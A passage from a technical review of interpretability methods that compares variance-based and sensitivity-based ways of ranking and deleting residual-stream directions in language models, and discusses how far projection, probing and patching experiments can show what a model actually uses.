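| Estimated KL after deletion | 0.045 | 0.50 |
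| Exact KL after deletion | 0.044 | 0.43 |

SliceGPT would delete B rather than A because B's mean square is a ninth of A's, but deleting B would do about ten times as much damage. Ranking by sensitivity alone is no better. Deleting a direction as sensitive as B but with a mean square of 0.01 would do only 0.005 nats of damage, so that direction should be deleted before A. The last row shows that the approximation gets worse as the change grows.

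For several deleted directions, the estimate becomes

½ Tr(UᵀCU UᵀHU) = ½ Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ and hᵢⱼ are the entries of C and H along the deleted directions. The terms with i ≠ j can have either sign. If the components along two directions tend to rise together and push the prediction in opposite ways, deleting both does less harm than the separate costs suggest. The best 100 directions to delete are therefore not necessarily the 100 that cost least individually.

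This makes the exact problem hard, so Thrash and colleagues solve an easier one. For two positive numbers a and b, the product ab is the smallest value that ¼(τa + b/τ)² takes as τ varies. For a single direction, the best choice is therefore an eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of

τC + H/τ

for the right τ. For several directions, taking the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues minimizes only an upper bound on the cost. A large τ favours the variance ranking and a small one the sensitivity ranking. The researchers try five values and keep the subspace with the lowest estimated cost.

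The estimate depends on four simplifications:

- The change is small enough for the quadratic formula to hold.
- Deletions at different layers don't interact.
- Changes to different tokens in the same text don't interact.
- One average H can replace each token's own sensitivity.

Thrash and colleagues tested the last of these simplifications on 128 tokens. They scaled the deletions from different candidate subspaces to the same total squared length, then compared the effect on the output computed with the average H to the effect computed with each token's own H. The two correlated strongly at the layers they examined. The first simplification is the most doubtful, because removing 30% of the stream's dimensions is not a small change. It raises the KL divergence by about a nat or more in most of their models.

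### What sensitivity adds

The researchers fitted both rankings to 1,024 passages of educational web text (FineWeb-Edu), each 2,048 tokens long, and measured the damage on Wikipedia text. They also averaged accuracy over seven tests of common sense and general knowledge. With 30% of the stream's dimensions removed from instruction-tuned models, the results were:

| Model | KL, variance only | KL, with sensitivity | Accuracy, variance only | Accuracy, with sensitivity | Accuracy, unpruned |
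| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.58 | 0.94 | 47.4% | 49.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.01 | 1.43 | 54.0% | 55.7% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 57.4% | 59.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.05 | 0.89 | 54.0% | 55.8% | 70.1% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 1.49 | 1.23 | 61.8% | 64.9% | 73.0% |

In the smallest model, perplexity rose from 11.8 to 57.2 under the variance ranking and to 30.1 under the sensitivity ranking. Log perplexity therefore rose by 1.58 and 0.94 nats, the same as the KL divergences, so perplexity and KL divergence give the same comparison here. Even with the better ranking, the typical probability of the right token fell to about two fifths of its original value, so the stream dimensions that look most dispensable still matter when they are removed everywhere at once.

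Ranking directions by sensitivity rather than variance lowered the KL divergence and perplexity in every comparison, but by very different amounts. In Mistral 7B, the KL was only 6% lower with 30% of the dimensions removed, so variance is already a good guide there. The improvement was usually larger when fewer dimensions were removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, sensitivity lowered the KL by 46% with 10% of the dimensions removed and by 29% with 30% removed. This may be because the quadratic formula becomes less accurate as the deletions grow.

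### Ranking the unembedding's directions

Most of the simplifications aren't needed at the model's last step, because no later layers or other tokens are involved and the token probabilities give the sensitivity exactly. Xu used this to test the ranking by singular value directly. He removed 5, 10 or 20% of the unembedding's directions without retraining and compared the loss with that from random removals of equal rank. Each removal replaced the component with its mean.

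Let aᵢ be the difference between a state's component along singular direction vᵢ and its mean. The expected Fisher term of removing that direction is then

κᵢ = ½ E[aᵢ² σᵢ² Var_p(uᵢ)]

with the average taken over calibration documents. The three factors are how much the state varies along the direction, how strongly the unembedding amplifies it, and how much its effect differs between plausible tokens. Unlike Thrash and colleagues, Xu multiplies the factors for each document before averaging, so the estimate allows for a direction that varies most when the prediction is most sensitive to it.

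The usual ranking by σᵢ leaves out the first and last factors. Removing the 20% of directions with the smallest σᵢ raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than random removal did, while removing the 20% with the smallest κᵢ raised it by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less. The two sets of removed directions overlapped by at most 27%. When only 5% of directions were removed, the advantage of κᵢ over random removal was too small to establish in three of the ten models.

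Results from Xu's third method suggest that the probability weighting does not explain this improvement. The method, whitened truncation, which Xu adapted from a compression method called SVD-LLM, uses the non-orthogonal projector to minimize the average squared change in the logits on the calibration texts, counting every token equally. It still raised the loss less than the κᵢ ranking did in eight of the ten models at 5 and 10%, and in nine at 20%.

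This comparison is slightly unfair because whitened truncation can remove any subspace, whereas κᵢ is only used to choose among the unembedding's singular directions. Xu therefore also tried whitened truncation with the probability-weighted sensitivity in place of the equal weighting. The probability weighting raised the loss less than the equal weighting in only one of the three Llama and Qwen models at 5%, and in none at 10 or 20%. In the seven Pythia models, it did better in two at 5%, three at 10% and four at 20%.

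Most of the harm from the singular-value ranking therefore seems to come from ignoring how the states vary. At 20%, about half of the subspace that whitened truncation removed (47 to 63%) lay in the four bottom bands, so it kept a good part of the directions that the singular-value ranking would have discarded. Whitened truncation does well because it changes the logits so little in total. This doesn't make logit distance a good measure of importance, because for almost every model, whitened truncation still raised the loss more per unit of logit distance than random removal did.

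### Measuring each removal

One could rank directions without formulas by removing each one and measuring the effect on the output. Belrose and colleagues took a similar approach with the tuned lens in 2023. Their procedure, causal basis extraction, ranks directions by the KL divergence that removing them causes.

Measuring each direction's effect directly needs no quadratic approximation, but removing directions one at a time puts all the redundant ones near the bottom of the ranking, where a nested filter deletes them together. This may be one reason tailcalled's curve recovered more slowly after he reordered the directions by their individual effects.

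Direct measurement also takes a lot of compute, because testing every direction of a 4,096-dimensional stream separately at 32 layers requires about 131,000 evaluations of the text. Computing the sensitivity matrix H takes much less. For each position, Thrash and colleagues sampled a token from the model's prediction and computed how its log-probability changes with the stream vector, which takes only a backward pass. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 9 minutes on one H100 GPU, and the whole calibration took 74 minutes, compared with 63 for SliceGPT.

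### Choosing directions by what they are for

KL divergence and average loss measure how much a direction matters for prediction in general, so someone looking for a particular function may need a different ranking. In the preprint *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) looked for directions that matter for induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the current token when it appeared earlier in the text.

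Wang's method, reader-writer PCA, starts from the weights. Each attention head has four matrices that connect it to the residual stream. For these and for the model's embedding and unembedding matrices, it computes

S = Σ XXᵀ / Tr(XXᵀ)

with the sum over all the matrices X. Dividing by the trace gives each matrix the same total weight. The leading eigenvectors of S are the directions that the heads, taken together, read from and write to most strongly. From the top ten, Wang kept the two with the highest ratio of positional to token content, since induction depends on knowing where earlier tokens were. For the Pythia models, which have no matrix of position vectors, Wang estimated the positional content from activations, so there the method doesn't rely on weights alone.

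To test the pair, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The drop in loss from the original tokens to the copy measures copying ability. Wang then deleted the pair from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding, and did the same with the two directions with the largest variance at the middle layer. The table shows how much of the copying ability each deletion removed and, in brackets, how many nats it added to the loss on ordinary text.

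| Model | Reader-writer PCA | Largest variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 92% (1.6) | 87% (7.0) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 83% (3.4) | 89% (7.7) |
| GPT-2 Large | 82% (1.3) | 87% (3.4) |
| Pythia-160M | 96% (8.1) | 42% (3.8) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 86% (9.7) | 78% (7.2) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% (8.6) | 85% (8.2) |

Wang emphasizes that only reader-writer PCA worked at every scale, but the variance ranking removed at least 78% of the copying in five of the six models, and slightly more than Wang's method in GPT-2 Medium and Large. The bracketed figures are better evidence for Wang's method in the GPT-2 models, where its pair of directions did much less damage to ordinary prediction for a similar drop in copying. In the Pythia models, prediction loss rose by 8 to 10 nats, which means the models hardly work at all, since guessing evenly among their roughly 50,000 tokens would give a total loss of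 only 10.8 nats. The drop in copying there is therefore no evidence that the two directions are specific to induction.

Eigenvalue size was again a poor guide to which directions mattered in Wang's method. When Wang picked the two largest eigenvalues of S in Pythia-160M and ignored position, deleting them removed only 46% of the copying ability instead of 96%.

The last column also shows that the directions with the highest variance strongly affect the output. Deleting the top two of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions raised the loss on ordinary text by 7.0 nats, compared with 0.1 for two random dimensions. This increase may come mainly from disrupting attention sinks and normalization rather than from losing information about the text, because in five of the six models the top two directions span nearly the same plane as the two coordinates with the largest activations.

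### Information in directions of small variance

A direction can also separate two kinds of text very well while accounting for almost none of the variance. Suppose true statements average +1 along some direction and false ones average −1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. The groups hardly overlap, because the midpoint is four standard deviations from either average. If the stream's total variance is 1,000, the variance along this direction is about 1.06, or 0.1% of the total, so keeping only the highest-variance directions could easily discard it. Removing it might also barely change the average loss, if few tokens depend on whether an earlier statement was true.

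In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for truth directions in Llama and Gemma models. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," from false ones. To plot the activations at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, they projected them onto the truth direction and the perpendicular direction with the largest variance. Together, the two directions captured 34% of the variance on average across their tasks. That figure doesn't show how much of the variance lies along the truth direction, because they chose the second direction for its variance.

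Poulis and colleagues found that, between layers 4 and 10, classifiers trained on plain statements labelled almost all negated true statements as false and negated false ones as true. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning flips with negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while the direction that works for both kinds of sentence explained only about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the other. Ranking by variance at layer 7 would therefore favour a direction that depends on the word "not" over one that tracks truth. These experiments show what a classifier can read from the stream, but not whether the model uses these directions, because Poulis and colleagues didn't delete them.

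### When variance is enough, and what a measured ranking costs

Ranking by variance works adequately when variance differs much more between directions than sensitivity does. If the largest sensitivity at a layer is h, deleting a direction with mean square c raises the average loss by at most about ch/2 under the quadratic formula. Deleting a direction with almost no variance therefore has little effect on average loss, unless the model is extremely sensitive to it. The ranking is less reliable in the middle of a smoothly falling spectrum. If two directions have mean squares of 1.0 and 1.2, a modest difference in sensitivity is enough to reverse their order of importance.

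A measured ranking handles such cases better, but it depends on the text used to measure it. So does the variance ranking. Thrash and colleagues repeated the pruning with RedPajama, a broader collection of texts, in place of FineWeb-Edu. For Llama 3.2 3B with 30% removed, they report:

| Calibration text | Ranking | KL on Wikipedia text | Perplexity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | Variance only | 1.58 | 57.2 | 47.4% |
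| FineWeb-Edu | With sensitivity | 0.94 | 30.1 | 49.4% |
| RedPajama | Variance only | 1.11 | 36.8 | 43.2% |
| RedPajama | With sensitivity | 0.84 | 29.6 | 44.0% |

Changing the calibration text improved the variance ranking's KL by 0.47 nats, compared with 0.64 nats from adding sensitivity. But it lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points, more than adding sensitivity raised it. A direction's rank therefore depends partly on the calibration text. For tests of mathematics and instruction following, Thrash and colleagues switched to example conversations and measured sensitivity only on the assistant's replies.

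Fitting the calibration text more closely can also raise the KL on other text. In Llama 3.1 8B, another 10,000 optimization steps at each pruning site lowered the KL slightly on the calibration text. On Wikipedia text, the KL rose from 0.88 to 0.92 with 20% removed, and rose a little at 25 and 30%. Average accuracy improved by up to 0.6 points, so this is only mild evidence of overfitting, but it shows that the estimated damage was no longer a reliable guide to the damage on other text. More calibration data helped mainly up to about 500 to 1,000 passages, or one to two million tokens.

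A likelihood curve built on a measured ranking therefore needs separate texts for fitting and scoring, as with tailcalled's subspaces. The weighting τ should also stay fixed along the curve. If τ changes with the number of directions, the subspace for 200 directions may not contain the one for 100, and the difference in loss between them then doesn't measure the effect of adding the second hundred.

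## Whether the projected model is evidence about the original

A likelihood curve shows how a model predicts with part of its residual stream missing, but people want conclusions about the model as it normally runs. They often put these conclusions as "this subspace carries the information", which can mean any of three things:

- A classifier can decode the information from the subspace.
- The model uses the information in the subspace for its predictions.
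- The model stores the information in the subspace and nowhere else.

Suppose a model holds the same number z along two directions, a and b, and its later layers read only a.

| Deleted | Loss | Can a classifier still find z in the stream? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | rises | yes, along b |
| b | unchanged | yes, along a |
| a and b | rises | no |

A classifier can decode z from either direction, but the model uses only the copy along a, and neither direction is the only place where the model stores z. A rise in loss is therefore evidence that the model uses what was deleted, even when another copy survives. If the loss stays flat, that is evidence that the model can do without what was deleted on these texts, even when a classifier could read a lot from it. Neither result supports the claim that the information is nowhere else. That claim would also require searching the rest of the stream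 and finding nothing, and the search could still miss information in a form the classifier can't read.

Even evidence that the model uses a component of the residual stream doesn't show what content that component carries. Token 0's constant vector in LLaMA 2 is an example.

### Information that is easy to decode but not used

The difference between decoding and use is easiest to see when the experimenter chooses directions by their content. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an older language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from BERT's vectors, then projected the vectors onto the subspace that the classifier ignores. They repeated both steps on the projected vectors until a new classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then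 they checked whether BERT's word predictions had become worse. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

These are the results for the last layer, with no words hidden from the model:

| Property | Classifier accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
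| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The classifier detected phrase boundaries accurately, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties the researchers tested, classifier accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing each one, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

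BERT may still use phrase boundaries. When the words are visible, the task is close to copying. When the researchers hid each word from the model, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removing the phrase information in the middle layers also did more damage. A flat result at one layer on one task is therefore weak evidence about other layers and tasks.

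The opposite mistake is to attribute all the damage from a projection to the loss of the property it targets. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role in its sentence, the procedure removed up to 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Word accuracy fell to 7%, but removing random directions also lowered it to 12%. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave each property back to the model as an explicit label and retrained the last step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the removed directions must have contained other information that BERT needed.

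This problem is worse for singular bands, because the experimenter chooses them by the size of their singular values and not by their content. The experimenter could also try the restoring step here by guessing what the band carries, supplying it separately, and measuring how much of the loss this recovers.

### Repair by later layers

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers of BERT and trained new classifiers on the layers that followed. When the words were visible, later layers recovered much of the information about parts of speech. Classifiers on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual after a removal in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate after a removal in the upper layers.

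The removal deletes only what a linear classifier can read. A later layer can convert what remains into a linear form again, or recompute the property from the word itself. Such recovery is direct evidence against the claim that the information was only in the deleted directions. It doesn't show that the model used the recovered information. Testing that would require another removal at a later layer. Recovery also depends on the task. With the words hidden, removing part-of-speech information from the second layer left all later classifiers at 33 to 42% accuracy, hardly better than the 32% from guessing the most common label.

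Repair can also hide a component that the model uses, as the backup heads did in Gong and colleagues' experiment. If the three main heads in that experiment wrote into one band, a curve for that band could be almost flat.

Whether this is an error depends on the question. The flat curve is acceptable for compressing the model, because the compressed model will have the same backups. It doesn't show how the original model makes its prediction, since the backups may do little while the main heads are working. To measure the direct effect, one can delete the band and hold the later attention and MLP outputs at their original values, so that the loss changes only through the band's own contribution to the output. But this excludes the band's effects through later layers, including the whole effect of an attention sink, so it can't replace the ordinary curve.

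Deleting the band again after every layer stops later layers from writing back into it, but they can still use other directions. Xu chose the final state partly because no layers come after it to compensate for the deletion.

### States the model never produces

A projection can create a stream vector that no text would produce, and later layers may respond to it in ways they otherwise never do. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple geometric case. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of the former with the second coordinate of the latter gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and lies outside. Enough exchanges of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box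 whose sides are parallel to the axes.

Projection can also produce states that the model never reaches naturally. If the disc of natural states is centred on (5, 5), setting the second coordinate to zero moves every state far outside it, while replacing that coordinate with its mean keeps every state inside. But if the natural states form a ring, replacing the coordinate with its mean moves (5, 6) to (5, 5), the empty centre. Using the mean is therefore safer than using zero, but it doesn't guarantee a natural state.

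Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move the activations of real models. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, one replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents activations as sums of a few learned features), and one exchanges components along trained directions. All three moved the activations further from the natural distribution than two natural samples are from each other. They didn't test singular directions, and they stress that the shift doesn't by itself make a method's conclusions wrong.

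Adding a change v to an activation h doesn't affect the output of a matrix W if W sends v to zero, because then W(h + v) = Wh. This condition rarely holds in the middle of a language model, where many components read the residual stream. It doesn't hold for the unembedding's bottom band either, because the singular values there are small but in most models not near zero.

To show how a shift does harm, the paper constructs a small network with four inputs (a, b, c, d) and three neurons:

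- n₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- n₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)
- n₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network outputs class A if the sum of its neurons is positive, and class B otherwise. On natural inputs, n₃ is always zero. Adding the average difference between the classes changes the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network then outputs A, as an experimenter would hope. But n₃ is the only active neuron, and it plays no part in recognizing a natural A.

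The paper doesn't apply a projection to this network, but it is easy to do. The input c is 1 in every natural state, so it carries no information about the class. Deleting it gives:

| Natural state | Class | Neurons before | Neurons after deleting c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0, 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
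| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Replacing c with its mean of 1 would change nothing. Deleting c, however, activates n₃ for class A and has no effect on class B, which makes c appear related to the class.

Such side effects can also appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the patched state gives class A when a context value is below 0.75 and a third class, C, when it is above. Without the patch, the context value can produce C only if it exceeds 1. The patch would look safe on a test set whose context values were all below 0.75.

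These are constructed examples, and Grant and colleagues don't estimate how often hidden pathways explain the effect of an intervention on a real model. They also say they have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Among the projection experiments, tailcalled's is probably the most suspect, because the layers' writes became far larger than normal in the middle of the curve. A loss measured there reflects the model's abnormal state at least as much as it reflects the deleted directions.

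The paper's remedy is to add a penalty while training directions, so that exchanging components along them produces states close to natural ones. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In simulated data, directions with a smaller shift also transferred better to new classes. Singular directions aren't trained this way, so the penalty can't be applied to them directly. One can still measure and report the shift, and check whether neurons in later MLPs have activations outside their range on ordinary text.

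The concern is much smaller at the final layer, because there are no later neurons for an unusual state to activate. If the normalization's scale is held fixed, replacing a band's component with its mean subtracts exactly what that component's deviation from the mean contributes to the logits in the original model. Xu notes that the changed states may not occur naturally. This still matters when interpreting the new prediction, but the amount removed is a property of the original model.

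At the other extreme, token 0's vector never varies between texts, so any change makes it unnatural and no donor text can supply an alternative. Cancedda's conclusion about the attention sink therefore needs support from a different kind of experiment. Xiao and colleagues provide some support with their finding that models fail without the first tokens in the attention window. Removing those tokens also puts a model in an unusual situation, but it shares few possible artefacts with applying a spectral filter.

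### Activating a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific way in which an intervention can mislead. It studies subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component in a subspace with the same component from a donor activation. The prediction can change as expected even if the model doesn't keep the relevant information in that subspace.

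Consider two hidden values (h₁, h₂) of an MLP. Later layers ignore h₁ completely and respond to h₂. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). So h₁ distinguishes the prompts but has no effect, and h₂ could have an effect but is always 0. They call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant. Now patch from A into B along different directions:

| Patched direction | New state for prompt B | What later layers receive |
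| --- | --- | --- |
| none | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| the whole plane | (1, 0) | 0 |

Patching along the diagonal direction changes the output because the direction combines h₁, which differs between the prompts, with h₂, which affects the output. The components of A and B along it are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds (1, 1), which is √2 times the direction. Later layers then receive a signal that this MLP doesn't send on either prompt. Replacing the MLP's entire state has no effect, which shows that the MLP doesn't normally pass this information on.

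Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They measured the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

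| What they patched | Direction in an MLP's hidden layer | Direction in the residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix sends to zero. That matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so it sends at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. In the residual stream after the same layer, every direction can affect some later component. For the second row in that column, the researchers therefore counted as disconnected the part of the direction that doesn't affect where three important later heads attend. Almost all of the effect remained without that part.

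They argue that such directions exist in nearly every MLP between a component that writes a feature and another that reads it. They found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to explain if the direction reflects something the MLP has learned.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations generally have a part that the next matrix ignores, so relying on such a part doesn't disqualify a direction.

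Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. It turns a number x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues consider h₃ the genuine direction, since the signal passes through it, and (1, 1, 0)/√2 the illusory one. The genuine direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Wu and colleagues patched from x = 5 into x = 1 using only (0, 0.4, 0.2). The output rose from 1 to 1.8, compared with 5 when patching the whole direction, so only a fifth of the effect remained and the genuine direction failed the test.

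However, this result comes from using a vector shorter than unit length. Exchanging the component along a line requires a unit vector, here (0, 2, 1)/√5. The hidden values then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the honest direction passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that using unit vectors would make the failure worse, but in this calculation it removes the failure. The toy network is still too small for the test to distinguish the honest direction from the illusory one. Its output depends on only one direction, so removing the part of the illusory direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only that direction, and the illusory direction passes too. In GPT-2, where the output matrix reads 768 dimensions, the test separates the two directions in the table.

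Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. Patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several such components together could change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, trained each direction on a single pair of facts and never tested it on others. The two groups agree on the main measurements, since Wu and colleagues also got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Their remaining disagreement is about which units an explanation should use. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden values can turn the illusory direction into the genuine one. Their case depends on treating the MLP as a unit of its own, and the random-weights result is a good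 reason to do so here.

### From patching to projection

The same thing can happen when an experimenter deletes a direction. Deleting (1, 1)/√2 from the activations for the two prompts in the first example turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5). Later layers used to receive 0 for both prompts and now receive −0.5 for one and 0.5 for the other, so the deletion has given them information that distinguishes the prompts. Replacing the component with its mean gives the same result, because the mean over the two prompts is zero.

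For a whole band, let P be its projector and suppose a later component reads the stream h along w. If it normally receives nothing, then

w · Ph + w · (h − Ph) = 0

Deleting the band removes w · Ph but leaves the other term. Unless both terms were already zero, they no longer cancel, and the component receives a signal of size |w · Ph|. The rise in loss may therefore come from a component that is inactive in the original model. This can't happen if both directions in the example lie inside the band, because deleting them leaves (0, 0). But the unembedding's bands don't depend on what heads and MLPs read, so a band will often contain only one direction of such a pair.

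Makelov and colleagues used an intervention of almost this form to imitate edits of single facts in GPT-2 XL. They replaced a hidden state x with x − (v · x)v, which is a projection when v has length one, though they allowed other lengths. In a range of middle layers, this intervention changed facts about as well as the edits did. When they removed the disconnected part of v, the effect almost disappeared.

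The experiments on singular directions should have less trouble, for two reasons. First, nobody tuned the unembedding's bands to raise the loss, whereas DAS searches for a direction that produces a given effect and can easily find an oblique one that exploits a dormant pathway. A band would cut across such a pathway only by accident, and random subspaces do that too. Second, the experiments filter the residual stream or what an MLP writes to it, not the MLP's hidden layer, which has thousands of ignored dimensions.

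In another respect, deletion is weaker evidence than patching. A deletion counts as a success if the loss rises for any reason, while a successful patch has to produce one particular answer, which most kinds of damage wouldn't do. Xu's replacements from matched donors are closer to patching in this way, because they had to move the prediction towards a particular token and do it better than random replacements.

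### Checks on a projection experiment

None of the three main studies ran all the checks below. Some checks don't apply to every design. For instance, directions taken from the unembedding aren't fitted to text.

| Check | Mistake it catches | Made by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the loss on held-out text | A subspace fitted to particular words seems to work in general | Xu; tailcalled in part, by generating new text |
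| Compare with equally many random directions | The band seems special, but any deletion of its rank would do as much damage | Cancedda, Xu |
| Compare with random changes of equal length | The band seems sensitive only because more of the vector lies in it | Xu |
| Replace the component with its mean | The loss of a constant looks like the loss of information | Xu |
| Replace the component with a donor's | An unusual value, such as zero, causes the damage | Cancedda, Xu |
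| Treat Token 0 separately | Damage to the attention sink looks like lost information about the text | Cancedda; not needed in Xu's design, which changes only the last token |
| Run with the normalization's scale both fixed and recomputed | Rescaling of the remaining directions looks like an effect of the deleted ones | Xu |
| Report results for each document | A few documents produce the average effect | Xu; tailcalled in part, with a threshold for each text |
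| Test several models | A peculiarity of one model looks like a general fact | Cancedda (three sizes of one family), Xu (ten models from three families) |
| Prevent or limit repair by later layers | A band that the model uses looks unused | Xu, at the final state; tailcalled in part, by filtering the writes of every layer |
| Compare altered activations with natural ones | The loss reflects an abnormal state of the model | tailcalled in part, by measuring the length of the writes |
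| Test the same claim with an independent intervention | An artefact of projection looks like a property of the model | None of the three; for the sink, Xiao and colleagues' earlier experiment serves this purpose |
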